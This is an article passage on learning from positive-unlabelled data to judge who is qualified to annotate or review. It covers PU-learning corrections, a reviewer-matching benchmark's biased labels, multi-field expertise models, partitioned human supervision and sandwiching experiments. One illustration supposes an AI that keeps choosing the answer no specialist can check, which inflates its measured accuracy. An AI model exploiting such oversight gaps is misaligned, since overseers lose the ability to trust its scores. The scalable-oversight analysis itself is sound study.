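Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked out what such software actually learns. Let x be everything the developer knows about a person apart from the mark, such as their job and degree. Suppose also that only qualified people have marks. (Real publication records break this rule, since Kai, the statistician on the cold-battery paper, could get a mark for battery chemistry.) Then:

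p(marked | x) = p(qualified and marked | x)

= p(qualified | x) × p(marked | qualified, x)

= p(qualified | x) × c

and dividing both sides by c gives

p(qualified | x) = p(marked | x) / c

Here c is the share of qualified people who have a mark. The third line is true only if c is the same for every x, meaning every qualified person is equally likely to have a mark. Elkan and Noto call this the "selected completely at random" assumption.

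If the assumption holds, software trained to tell marked people from unmarked ones still ranks people correctly, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order. But the scores are too low for an unadjusted cut-off. Suppose c is 0.4 and a certain kind of engineer has a 0.3 chance of having a mark. The chance that such an engineer is qualified is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75, but a cut-off of 0.5 rejects them all. It rejects everyone else too, because nobody's chance of having a mark can exceed 0.4. Elkan and Noto multiply the cut-off by c, which lowers it to 0.2.

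They also give the chance that someone is qualified when the developer already knows that they have no mark:

p(qualified | x, unmarked) = ((1 − c) / c) × p(marked | x) / (1 − p(marked | x))

For an unmarked engineer of this kind, the chance of being qualified is (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.3 / 0.7), or 64%. This is lower than the 75% chance before accounting for the missing mark, but "unqualified" would still be wrong for about two in three of these engineers.

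### A thousand people

Suppose 200 people in a pool of 1,000 are qualified for a task, and only 80 people, all of them qualified, have a mark. Then c is 80/200, or 0.4, and 120 of the 920 unmarked people are qualified. Three systems try to select the qualified people. The first selects all 200 qualified people and no one else, the second selects only the 80 marked people, and the third selects the 80 marked people and 60 of the qualified people without a mark. The developer checks all three using the marks as the answer key.

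| System | People selected | Precision according to the marks | True precision | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 200 | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Marked people and 60 others | 140 | 57% | 100% | 70% |
| Copies the marks | 80 | 100% | 100% | 40% |

If people with no evidence of qualifications are recorded as unqualified, each qualified person a system finds among them counts as an error and lowers its measured precision. A developer who chose by measured precision would then pick the system that finds none of them.

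If c is known and the system made its selection without seeing the marks, the developer can correct the precision by dividing it by c. For the perfect system, this gives the correct 40% / 0.4, or 100%. For the system that copied the marks, it gives an impossible 250%, because that system saw them. Bekker and Davis note that recall is easier to estimate, since marked people are a fair sample of qualified people under the constant-c assumption. The developer can hide 20 of the marks and count how many of those 20 people a system finds, which would be none for the copying system.

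*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) tested corrections of this kind on a range of datasets. The uncorrected figures typically understated how well a system performed, and the corrected ones were more accurate in every case. It recommends reporting both.

The corrections need a value for c, which can't be calculated from the marks alone. Eighty marks in a pool of 1,000 could mean that 200 people are qualified and 40% of them have marks, or that 800 are qualified and 10% have marks. Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging p(marked | x) over people who have a mark. This works if everyone who resembles the marked people is qualified. If only half of them are, the estimate is half the true value, and a developer whose pool has 200 qualified people would conclude that it has 400.

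Elkan and Noto tried their method on a specialised database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. They treated 2,453 of its records as marked and 4,906 records from a general protein database as unmarked. They knew from earlier work that 348 of the unmarked records belonged in the specialised database. Their estimates of c, the share of qualifying records that were marked, were within 0.15% of the true value, 0.876. With 100 false positives allowed, their better method missed 7.6% of the proteins that belonged, while the best previous method missed 9.6% and needed about 300 times as much training.

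The conditions were favourable, though, because seven in eight of the proteins that belonged had a mark, and software given the full answers could tell those that belonged from the others almost perfectly. A developer looking for annotators will probably have far fewer marks, and jobs and degrees separate qualified people from unqualified ones much less cleanly.

### When some qualified people are more likely to have a mark

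The constant-c assumption is badly wrong for publications, because academics have to publish and most practitioners don't. If the 200 qualified people are 120 academics and 80 practitioners, and 72 of the academics but only 8 of the practitioners have a mark, the overall c is still 0.4.

| | Qualified | Marked | Estimate after dividing by 0.4 | True share marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 120 | 72 | 180 | 60% |
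| Practitioners | 80 | 8 | 20 | 10% |

The estimates add up to the correct total of 200, so checking the total would not reveal the error. But the developer now believes that 10% of the qualified people are practitioners, when 40% are.

The records can also rank people in the wrong order. Suppose practitioners are 90% likely to be qualified and academics 30% likely, but a qualified practitioner has a 10% chance of being recorded as qualified and a qualified academic a 60% chance. Practitioners then have a 9% chance of being recorded as qualified (0.9 × 0.1) and academics an 18% chance (0.3 × 0.6), so software trained on these records ranks the academics higher.

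Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, let the chance of a mark differ from person to person. They call it the propensity score:

e(x) = p(marked | qualified, x)

Each marked person then represents 1/e qualified people, where e is that person's propensity. A marked practitioner has a propensity of 0.1 and counts as ten, so the 8 marked practitioners represent 80. The 72 marked academics each have a propensity of 0.6, so they represent 120. During training, the software counts each marked practitioner as ten positive examples and subtracts nine negative ones, because about nine qualified practitioners are unmarked for each marked one.

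This gives the right answer on average if the developer knows the propensities. If not, the developer has to assume something about them. An unmarked group may contain few qualified people, or many who rarely get marks, and if any person could have any propensity, the data would fit both explanations equally well. Bekker and colleagues therefore assume that the propensity depends on only some of what the developer knows, such as whether the person works at a university. The developer could then split the pool into academics and practitioners and estimate a separate c for each. But each estimate, like the original one, needs an extra assumption, for instance that everyone who has run a battery-testing laboratory is qualified. If a tenth of the practitioners who have done so are marked, then c for practitioners is 0.1.

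Splitting the pool becomes impractical when many characteristics affect the propensity, so Bekker and colleagues also built a method that alternates between estimating who is positive and estimating how likely each positive is to have a mark. They tested it on eight datasets, hiding labels so that the propensities ran from 0.2 to 0.8. It ranked cases significantly better than methods that assume a constant c. However, they had created the characteristics that determined the marks and specified them in the method's input, whereas a developer would have to guess which characteristics to include.

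They found that treating everything unmarked as negative sometimes worked better than the simpler correction, which assumes a constant c. Methods that make this assumption are designed to select the right number of positives, but if they select the wrong ones, they add false positives to the false negatives. In the example, a developer who expects 180 qualified academics will look for 60 who don't exist.

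Small propensities also make estimates less reliable. If the developer estimates the practitioners' propensity at 0.05 instead of 0.1, the 8 marked practitioners appear to represent 160 people instead of 80. *PUe* (2026), which combines estimated propensities with existing methods for positive-unlabelled data, warns that the bias can become large when a wrong estimate is close to zero. Chance adds error even when the propensity is correct. If each of the 80 qualified practitioners independently has a 10% chance of a mark, the number of marks will usually fall between 3 and 13, which gives estimates from 30 to 130.

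If a group's propensity is zero, no weighting can help. Nobody in Paul's laboratory is allowed to publish, so there is no marked colleague who could be given more weight to stand in for the rest. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, state explicitly that every kind of positive must have some chance of being marked. The developer also has to know what determines that chance, and a factor such as an employer's secrecy rules rarely appears on a CV. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) points out that marks may depend on things missing from the data, in which case even the weaker assumption of varying propensities fails.

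Kumagai and colleagues report that existing methods for uneven marking get drastically worse when their assumptions fail. Their own method adds a new kind of information, a confidence score for each marked case, which is the probability that a case with those characteristics is positive. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

e(x) = p(marked | x) / p(qualified | x)

The software estimates the top of the fraction from the marks and takes the bottom from the confidence score. If practitioners of a certain kind have a 9% chance of a mark and the confidence is 90%, their propensity is 0.1. The scores can be too high or too low overall and still lead to the best ranking if they put cases in the right order. This is promising for annotation if the scores come from tests or from several independent judges. If the developer bases them on publications, they will probably be too low for practitioners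 compared with academics, and the order will be wrong.

### OmniReview's "unqualified" reviewers

*OmniReview* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark for matching reviewers to papers, shows how easy the mistake is to repeat, even for people trying to avoid it. Huang and colleagues object that earlier benchmarks count only a paper's actual reviewers as right answers. Those reviewers are a tiny fraction of the people who could have done the job, so a system loses points for recommending someone equally good whom the editor never asked. They call this false-negative bias.

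They started from review records at the publisher Frontiers and linked them to two large databases of researchers. The result covers 202,756 review records, 150,287 people who had reviewed, and about 2.3 million candidates. An embedding model assigned every article to the closest subject in a standard classification of disciplines. For each reviewed paper, they then took its own category and a related neighbouring one, and defined three groups:

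- **historical reviewers**, who really did review the paper;
- **potential reviewers**, who did not, but have published substantially in the neighbouring category and at least once in the paper's own;
- **unqualified candidates**, who have also published substantially in the neighbouring category, but never in the paper's own.

The second group is an improvement, because a system now gets credit for finding suitable people whom no editor chose. But a single paper separates it from the third. Suppose that a manuscript belongs to neural networks and that image processing is the neighbouring category. Someone who has worked on images for fifteen years and uses neural networks every day is "unqualified" until they publish a paper in the neural-network category. That paper makes them a potential reviewer, even if they know no more than they did before it was published. Huang and colleagues no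 longer treat people as unqualified because no editor selected them, but they now do so when people have never published in the manuscript's category.

Huang and colleagues did check the labels used for testing. The test set has 812 review records and about 14,000 candidates. Scholars with reviewing experience judged the expertise of the potential and unqualified candidates by comparing their publications with the paper's title and abstract. This should have caught some obvious errors, such as a relevant article in the wrong category, but it could not have caught someone like Paul, because the scholars looked only at publications. Huang and colleagues don't say how often the scholars disagreed with the rule, which would have been a useful measure of its quality.

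In a second check, scholars judged over five rounds whether articles belonged in the subjects that the software had given them, and on average 78.44% did. More than a fifth of the assignments were therefore wrong, so if a potential reviewer's place depends on one article, that article may well be irrelevant. The figure is less informative about the "unqualified" group. People are wrongly placed in that group when their relevant articles are assigned to other categories, and checking the articles inside a category doesn't show how many are missing from it. The software also gives each article only its closest subject, so a paper on neural networks for image processing may count towards image processing alone.

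Huang and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They describe publications and past assignments as proxies for suitability, warn that people with incomplete records may be underrepresented, and say that the 78.44% does not show that every candidate's label is correct. They also removed Frontiers reviewers who had no publication records, understandably, because they could not reliably identify these people or assess their expertise. But an editor had considered each of these reviewers able to review a paper, so removing them discarded some of the best available evidence about qualified people without records.

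One could also use the data to test the rule directly, by counting the historical reviewers who had never published in the category of the paper they reviewed. Each would have been unqualified under the rule, even though an editor trusted them with the paper. Huang and colleagues don't give this count.

They compared ten methods, including their own, Pro-MMoE, which combines language-model summaries of a candidate's papers with the original titles and abstracts. The first two columns below show average suitability scores from 0 to 1. The last two show the same kind of ranking measure as the telescope study's comparison with self-ratings, and a score of 1 means a perfect order.

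| Method | Score given to historical reviewers (higher is better) | Score given to "unqualified" candidates (lower is better) | Ranks historical above potential reviewers | Ranks potential reviewers above "unqualified" candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-MMoE | 0.885 | 0.190 | 0.794 | 0.881 |
| CoF, which combines several kinds of similarity | 0.877 | 0.368 | 0.774 | 0.879 |
| TF-IDF | 0.854 | 0.383 | 0.768 | 0.713 |
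| SPECTER2 | 0.835 | 0.481 | 0.748 | 0.801 |
| A language model asked for a score | 0.692 | 0.622 | 0.559 | 0.674 |

Pro-MMoE's one large advantage over CoF is in the second column, where it roughly halves the score of "unqualified" candidates. This result also depends most on the doubtful label. In training, the penalty for an "unqualified" candidate increases with the score Pro-MMoE gives them, up to three times the normal amount. If some of these candidates are in fact qualified, training penalises the model most when it correctly gives them high scores. Pro-MMoE's lead in the last column is only 0.002, from a single run, and CoF did better on a second measure of the same ranking.

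The third column keeps some of the bias that Huang and colleagues set out to remove, because the editor's choice still counts as the right answer. They present the measure as a test of whether software can imitate editors, and accept that editors may be biased. It is reasonable for that purpose, but an annotation developer should not use it to measure who would judge best.

### Unjudged items in search evaluation

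Researchers who evaluate search engines have faced a similar problem for decades. A complete test would require someone to judge every document for every query, which is impossible with millions of documents. At the Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running series of search evaluations, assessors judge only a pool of the top results from the participating systems. Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, point out that the standard measures then treat unjudged documents the same as those judged irrelevant.

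They proposed a measure called bpref, which ignores unjudged documents:

bpref = (1 / R) × sum over relevant documents of (1 − (number of judged irrelevant documents ranked higher) / R)

Bpref counts only the first R irrelevant documents in the ranking, where R is the number of documents judged relevant. To apply it to annotators, suppose a system ranks six people in this order: qualified, unknown, unqualified, unknown, qualified, unqualified. R is 2. The first qualified person has no unqualified people above them and contributes 1. The second has one and contributes 1 − 1/2, so bpref, the average of the two, is 0.75. Removing the two unknown people doesn't change this. Average precision, a standard measure, takes the precision at each qualified person's position and averages the results. It gives (1/1 + 2/5) / 2, or 0.70, with the unknown people in the list, and (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83,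 without them. The score is lower with them because average precision treats unknown people as unqualified, which penalises the system for ranking them above a qualified person.

Buckley and Voorhees randomly deleted more and more judgments from three large sets. Scores on the standard measures fell steadily, while bpref scores stayed much more stable. They also checked whether each measure still ranked the competing systems as it had with all the judgments. On the noisiest set, bpref's ranking stayed essentially the same until only half the judgments were left, and on another until only a quarter were left.

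Bpref cannot help a developer who has only publication marks, because it also requires people known to be unqualified, and only tests or checks of their work can identify such people.

The random deletions are also an easier test than real records. They resemble the constant-c assumption, whereas the people missing from publication records tend to be of particular kinds. Buckley and Voorhees were unsure whether bpref would be fair to a good but very unusual system that had not contributed to the pool. They had some reassuring evidence from one collection, where only 70 of the 124 sets of results had contributed but bpref agreed closely with the standard measure on all 124. Still, *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements* describes pooling as inherently biased against systems outside the pool. A new way of finding annotators, such as through patents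 or trade associations, is in the same position. Most of the people it finds will be unknown, so bpref will neither penalise nor credit the method for them.

### The feedback loop

Collecting more data, which would normally correct a bad first guess, doesn't do so here because the guess decides where the data comes from. Suppose the developer hires the 80 marked people from the earlier example. After a year it has 80 sets of work to examine, nearly all of it good, but it has learned nothing about the other 120 qualified people because they did no work for it. A model retrained on the year's results has many more examples of successful academics and hardly any of successful practitioners.

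The developer also sees only one kind of error. Someone will eventually notice the mistakes of an unqualified person who gets the job, but the developer never finds out how well a rejected person would have done it. Everyone hired could be excellent while the system misses 60% of the people who could do the work, and the developer would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied this loop in recruitment for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. The company rejected most applicants on the basis of their CVs, and only about 10% of those it interviewed got an offer, according to MIT Sloan's account of the research. The team compared three ways of choosing whom to interview. The first learned once from past decisions. The second kept adding the results of new interviews, but only for the people it had selected. The third also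 added the new results, and gave applicants a bonus when it was uncertain about them:

score = estimated chance of success + bonus for uncertainty

For instance, a developer who has hired many academics might estimate their chance of success at 0.90 with a bonus of 0.02, and the practitioners' at 0.80 with a bonus of 0.15. The practitioners' total is higher, at 0.95 compared with 0.92, so the developer tries some. The bonus shrinks as results come in. If the practitioners do well, their estimate rises. If they do badly, it falls, and the developer goes back to hiring academics, now with better evidence for that choice.

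In the company's data, the people selected by the third method were more diverse and more likely to get an offer than those selected by the company's own process. The ordinary learning methods also raised the rate of offers, but they selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. In simulations where the quality of applicants changed over time, the third method was also better at detecting those changes. These results count an offer as success, but an offer reflects the company's opinion of an applicant, not how well the applicant did the job. Annotation has an advantage here, because a developer can include items with settled answers and see who gets them right.

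People without a record can't easily break the loop themselves. Few offer to work for less until they have built a reputation, and *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets* (Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu, 2025) reports two likely reasons from a survey of novice online freelancers. The novices believe that employers take a low price as a sign of poor work, and they are unsure of their own ability. Someone like Paul, with nine years in a laboratory, may have fewer doubts about his ability, but he could still reasonably worry that a low price would make him look like a beginner.

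## What happens when a task spans several fields?

Matching software usually gives each person one score for a task, which works badly when the task draws on more than one field. Suppose a developer needs someone to judge an answer about a trial of a new heart drug, in which patients on the drug had fewer heart attacks but a fifth of them left early. A statistician knows how missing patients can distort the comparison, and a cardiologist knows whether the patients who left were probably the sickest. A sound judgement needs both, because the right statistical correction depends on why the patients left.

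The developer may find one person who knows all the fields, or several people who each know one. The developer may also not know which field a question belongs to. If a clinical trial's results look too good, for example, the cause could be the statistics, the choice of patients, the dose or the hospitals' records, and the developer may not know whom to ask until someone has found the cause.

### Why one score is not enough

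The scores below are invented. Amina, the cardiologist, and Kai, the statistician, are from earlier examples. Jonas is another cardiologist, and Noor has spent ten years analysing heart trials.

| Applicant | Cardiology | Trial statistics | Average | Best field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Amina | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Jonas | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Kai | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

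Noor has the highest average score, which is the right ranking if one person has to judge the answer alone. But if Noor is busy and the developer wants two people, Amina and Jonas have the next highest averages, and neither can check the statistics. Scoring people by their best field ranks Noor last, behind three people who each understand half the question.

Neither score helps when the field is unclear, because the software has to decide how much weight to give each column. It usually relies on the question's wording, so a question that often mentions the heart looks like cardiology even if the mistake in the answer is statistical.

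Keeping the columns separate solves part of the problem. *On Optimization of Expertise Matching* describes a goal called topic coverage, where the people assigned to a question should together cover all its aspects. A developer can check this by taking the highest score in each column among the people chosen. Amina and Jonas reach only 0.3 for statistics, while Amina and Kai reach 0.9 in both fields. Amina and Kai also score higher than Noor by this measure, which could be a mistake because Kai may not think to ask why the patients left and Amina may not realise that the reason matters.

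### Several profiles for one person

Someone can know two subjects without knowing how they combine. *Expertise Modeling for Matching Papers with Reviewers* (Mimno and McCallum, 2007) uses McCallum's own expertise as an example. He had worked on language using networks of probabilities, and separately on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. He had not worked on reinforcement learning for language, which dialogue systems use. A profile that pooled all his papers would wrongly match him with a paper on dialogue systems.

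One model divides each author's papers into clusters called personas. Authors get one persona for every 20 papers, rounded up, and each persona has its own mixture of topics. The model assumes that an author picks a persona before writing a paper and then draws the topic of each word from that persona's mixture. It uses the words in the papers to infer which papers belong together. For the computer scientist David Karger, it found separate personas for network algorithms, file sharing and web search, which largely matched the headings on his publications page.

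Mimno and McCallum tested this on papers from a machine-learning conference, using the 650 judgements from the third section. The judges gave the top grade to people who had written several papers on all of a submission's subjects together, and the next grade to people who had written about those subjects at various times. The table counts both grades as suitable.

| Method | Suitable people among the first 5 | Suitable people among the first 10 |
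|---|---|---|
| Words, with all of a person's papers joined together | 44.7% | 27.4% |
| Topics, with personas | 41.2% | 29.7% |
| Topics, without personas | 38.8% | 27.6% |
| Words, using only the best-matching paper | 34.7% | 25.0% |

The published percentages fit a test on 34 papers. If that was the sample, personas raised the number of suitable people slightly, from 66 to 70 out of 170 in the first column and from 94 to 101 out of 340 in the second. These gains are too small to be sure of, and with 75 topics instead of 200, personas made the first five recommendations worse. The second column is also less reliable because the judges rated only people whom at least one method had placed in its top five, and everyone else counted as unsuitable.

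Mimno and McCallum also give every author of a joint paper full credit for all of it. If Amina and Kai write up a heart trial together, each will seem able to combine cardiology with statistics. People with 20 papers or fewer get only one persona, so personas don't help with them.

### Accuracy that varies with the item

Personas describe what people have written. A developer who already has some of an annotator's work can instead estimate how accurate that person is on different kinds of item. Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling annotator expertise*, proposed a model for annotators who each know about different parts of a task. The longer version, *Learning from multiple annotators with varying expertise* (2013), gives this formula for items with two possible labels:

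chance that the annotator is right = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + γ))

Here x is a list of numbers describing the item, w lists the annotator's weight for each number, and γ is the annotator's general level. Suppose x contains the shares of a question that concern cardiology and statistics. If Amina's weights are 3 for cardiology and 0 for statistics, and her γ is 0, the formula gives her a 95% chance of being right about a pure cardiology question and a 50% chance, no better than guessing, for a pure statistics question.

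For a question that is half cardiology and half statistics, the formula gives her 82%. That is reasonable if knowing the cardiology is usually enough to answer it. But if nobody can answer the question without the statistics, she is still guessing. The formula adds up a person's strengths, so it can't represent a need for both fields unless the developer adds a number to x that is high only for questions that need both.

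Without an answer key, the software estimates the true labels from the annotators' labels and the items themselves. It then calculates how accurate each annotator would be on each kind of item if those estimates were right, uses these accuracies to improve the estimates, and repeats both steps until the results stabilize.

Yan and colleagues first tested the model with simulated annotators. They divided each of four datasets into five clusters and created five annotators, each always right in one cluster and wrong 35% of the time elsewhere. The model scored between 0.83 and 0.93 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, and clearly beat a model trained on the majority's labels. These simulated annotators fit the model's assumptions well, since each had a clear area of expertise.

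The tests with real doctors were smaller. Three radiologists labelled 75 suspicious areas in breast scans, and biopsies gave the true answers. The model learned from 40% of the cases and did better on the rest than any of the radiologists. In another test, five cardiologists judged heart scans from 220 patients. The software picked the cardiologist it rated best for each case, and a classifier trained on the resulting labels beat one trained on labels from randomly chosen cardiologists. This test had no biopsies, so the majority's opinion served as the truth, and a cardiologist who was right when the other four were wrong would have counted as mistaken.

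Other models also replace the single score. Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010) gave each image annotator separate values for competence, expertise and bias. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes later methods, including one that trains a separate model for each annotator to predict whether they will label a new item correctly.

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, applied the idea to training language models. Their basic method learns one number, β, for each annotator, and treats every label as a mixture of knowledge and guessing:

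p(label) = β × p(label according to the model) + (1 − β) / K

where K is the number of options. If Amina labels both cardiology and statistics questions, her β will fall between her reliability on the two. The software will then trust her too little on cardiology and too much on statistics. An extended version learns a separate β for each annotator on each task, which fixes this. However, it has to know which task every question belongs to, and each question can belong to only one. The heart-drug question belongs to two, and a question whose field is unclear can't be assigned to a task at all.

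On three sets of real labels, the basic method beat the best alternative by 2.9 percentage points on average. Ghiasvand and colleagues had built the pools from the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct answers, so telling them apart could improve results more than in an ordinary pool. The researchers tested the separate scores only with simulated annotators.

None of these models needs publications, but none can rate Paul, the battery engineer with no papers, until he has answered something.

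### Reviewers who know only part of a paper

Journals and conferences have long had to find reviewers for interdisciplinary work. In *Not real or too soft?*, Hyrynsalmi, Liebel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 73 software-engineering researchers about publishing work that draws on other disciplines, such as psychology. Forty-seven reported difficulties with review or acceptance. The most common complaint about reviewing was that reviewers lacked the expertise to judge the work, and fourteen researchers gave examples of this. One described a software-engineering reviewer who called parts of a paper incorrect, although a psychologist or AI researcher had led the work on those parts.

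Participants most often recommended inviting reviewers with the right expertise, from other disciplines if necessary. One suggested that each reviewer judge only the parts they know. For the heart-drug question, Kai would check the statistics and Amina the medicine. Neither would have to guess about the other's field, but someone would still have to combine their judgements. Participants reported that reviewers from different disciplines sometimes asked for conflicting changes. One complained that grant panels often have a single reviewer from each discipline, and that an interdisciplinary proposal can't fully satisfy either reviewer.

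The survey shows that these problems occur, but not how often. About 615 researchers received an email invitation and only 53 replied. The other 20 participants came through social media. Hyrynsalmi and colleagues point out that people who had received negative feedback were probably more likely to take part. The participants were also judging their own critics, and an author may attribute a fair objection to a reviewer's ignorance.

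### Problem-solvers from outside the field

When the field is unclear, a developer can show the question to many people and let them decide whether they can help. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2010) studied contests in which companies did this with scientific problems. Twenty-six firms from ten countries sent a network of up to 80,000 scientists 166 problems that the firms' laboratories had failed to solve. More than 12,000 scientists expressed interest in solving one. The firms judged the solutions without knowing who had written them.

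People who submitted a solution rated how far their expertise was from the problem's field. The further away it was, the more likely they were to win. Women also did significantly better than men, which Jeppesen and Lakhani interpret as an advantage of being outside a field's establishment. They suggest that outsiders see a problem differently and bring other methods to it. They cite a physicist who used electromagnetism to solve what a firm had considered a chemistry problem.

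The outsiders' success doesn't show that outsiders generally know more. Specialists inside the firms had already tried these problems, so the usual methods could solve few of those that remained. Entrants also decided for themselves whether to take part. A physicist who sees nothing useful to say about a chemistry problem doesn't enter, so the outsiders who do enter are unusually likely to have a good idea. Picking physicists at random would remove this advantage.

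Solving a problem also differs from judging an answer. A contest needs only one good solution, and the firm can easily discard many bad ones because it has clear criteria for success. A developer who pays annotators to grade answers usually has no such criteria and may use every grade. The study therefore supports letting people from other fields volunteer for a question, but not trusting their judgements without checking them.

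### Asking specialists only about their own field

In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose a way to measure an AI system's accuracy when nobody can answer the whole question. Each specialist says only whether the answer lies in their own field. The method is a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check unaided.

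Suppose an AI system reads reports of 1,000 trials, each with one main flaw, and has to say whether the flaw lies in the choice of patients, the statistics, the dose or the hospital records. The developer has a specialist for each area: a cardiologist, a statistician, a pharmacologist and a records expert. For every trial, the developer picks one of the four at random and asks whether the flaw is in their area. A "yes" gives the correct answer, while a "no" gives a complementary label, which rules out one option but leaves the other three open.

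Let K be the number of options and A the share of questions that the AI gets right. Among the questions where the specialist said no, let q be the share on which the AI avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. A correct AI answer always avoids it. A wrong answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, and because the developer chose the specialist at random, the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of them. A wrong answer therefore avoids it with probability (K − 2) / (K − 1), which gives:

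q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2) / (K − 1)

(K − 1)q = A + K − 2

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and q = 0.9, the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. In the example, about 250 trials get a "yes" and 750 get a "no". The AI is wrong about 225 of those 750, and in 75 of these, or a third, it chooses the option the specialist has just ruled out. The developer can see only those 75 errors among the 750 trials, so each one represents three errors.

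Each visible error stands for several, so the estimate is less precise than one from the same number of full answers. To match that precision, the developer needs 1 + (K − 2) / A times as many complementary labels, which is about four times as many in this example but 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%. Yin and colleagues therefore also combine the two kinds of label, giving more weight to whichever estimate is more precise.

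They tested the method on benchmarks with known answers. Two of these resemble a real division between specialists. In one, a language model sorted medical abstracts by type of disease, and in the other it sorted Japanese companies' financial reports into 16 industries. The table shows the estimated accuracy in percent, with the average standard deviation of the estimate after the ± sign.

| Benchmark | Full answers | Complementary labels only | Both combined |
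|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 70.4 ± 1.0 | 68.8 ± 1.1 | 69.7 ± 0.7 |
| Financial reports, 3,269 in the dataset | 21.7 ± 2.9 | 26.6 ± 5.9 | 22.6 ± 2.6 |
| Financial reports, 496 in the dataset | 19.4 ± 7.1 | 10.8 ± 16.5 | 18.0 ± 6.5 |

The combined estimate was the most precise in all three rows. Complementary labels alone worked well for the medical abstracts but poorly for the smaller set of financial reports, as the formula predicts when there are many options and accuracy is low.

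Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to guide two programs that automatically search for better ways to organise an AI system's work. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on questions in science, mathematics and medicine. This suggests that such labels can help improve an AI system as well as measure it. But the team tried guiding the search with each of q and the corrected accuracy, and reported whichever worked better, which may inflate the results.

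A program, not specialists, generated the "yes" and "no" labels in all of these experiments. It used the known answers, so every label was correct. The experiments confirm that the mathematics works when specialists make no mistakes, but they don't show how accurate real specialists would be.

### When specialists are wrong, overlap or are missing

The method depends on finding the right specialists, because someone who doesn't know a field well may miss problems in it. The calculations below are original illustrations, not results from Yin and colleagues. Suppose matching software has chosen the four specialists badly, and each wrongly rejects 30% of the flaws in their own area. Suppose also that these mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

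About 250 of the 1,000 trials still reach the specialist whose area contains the flaw, but 75 of them now get a "no" instead of a "yes". The AI is right in 70% of these 75 trials, or 52.5 on average, and these correct answers now look like errors. With the 75 real errors from before, there are 127.5 apparent errors among 825 "no" answers. So q falls to about 0.845, and the estimated accuracy falls from 70% to about 54%.

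The better an AI system is, the further its measured score falls below its true accuracy. With the same specialists, a system that is right 40% of the time would score 35%, while a perfect one would score 73%. The scores would still rank the systems correctly, so they might not mislead a developer who only wants to know which is better, but they would mislead one who wants to know whether a system is good enough to use.

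The developer can notice the problem by checking how many answers are "yes". If every question has exactly one right option and the developer picks specialists at random, a quarter of the answers should be "yes" when there are four specialists, but in this example only 17.5% are. The developer can also compare the AI's accuracy on the "yes" questions, still about 70%, with the 54% from the "no" questions.

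The developer needs to choose specialists at random, whereas matching software normally sends each question to the specialist whose work looks most relevant. With that kind of matching, many of the "no" answers will rule out the most tempting wrong option, which the AI will often have chosen too. If two-thirds of the AI's errors match the ruled-out option instead of one-third, q falls to 0.8 and the estimate to 40%.

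Overlapping fields cause a different problem. When a fifth of the patients leave a trial, the cardiologist and the statistician may each say that the flaw is in their field. If the AI blames the statistics, it is then marked right or wrong depending on which expert the developer asks. Both experts may also say no, each believing that the problem belongs to the other. Yin and colleagues leave overlapping fields, uncertain answers and biased answers for future work, but point to existing methods for handling imperfect complementary labels. The developer could merge the two options into one, but would then need someone like Noor, who knows both fields.

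The developer may also find no specialist for one of the fields. Suppose it can't find a pharmacologist because the qualified ones work for drug companies and have published little. Recording a "no" whenever the random choice falls on the empty place would count missing evidence as negative evidence. If the four kinds of flaw are equally common, this would lower the estimate from 70% to about 56%.

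Asking only the other three specialists is safer, but it can make the estimate too high. If the AI's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, the estimate is still 70%. But suppose the AI names the dose whenever it is wrong, except in trials where the dose really is the flaw. No specialist ever rules out the dose, so most of these errors go undetected, and the estimate rises to 90%. The AI would then name the dose in 40% of trials, although the dose is the flaw in only 25%. The developer doesn't know the true share, but if the AI keeps choosing the one option nobody can check, that is a good reason to look harder for a pharmacologist.

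## How can errors about who is qualified mislead the oversight of AI?

Partitioned supervision, described in the previous section, gives wrong scores when the developer misjudges who the specialists are. Similar errors can mislead experiments that test ways of overseeing AI. These experiments need experts to supply the right answers and non-experts to stand in for people overseeing a future AI that knows more than they do. If some of the supposed non-experts know the subject, their knowledge can make a method of oversight seem to work. The answers used to score the method may also be wrong if some of the supposed experts don't know the subject.

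### Sandwiching

In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts try to get reliable work out of an AI model that is better at a task than they are but worse than experts. Ajeya Cotra proposed the idea in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with medical advice. People without medical training are allowed to question the model, look for inconsistencies in its answers or retrain it, but not to ask a clinician or read the medical literature. Clinicians then judge the result. If it is about as good as what they could have got from the same model, the method might also work on future models that nobody can check.

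The non-experts therefore have to be known-unqualified. It isn't enough to recruit people with no record of expertise, since that leaves their qualification unknown.

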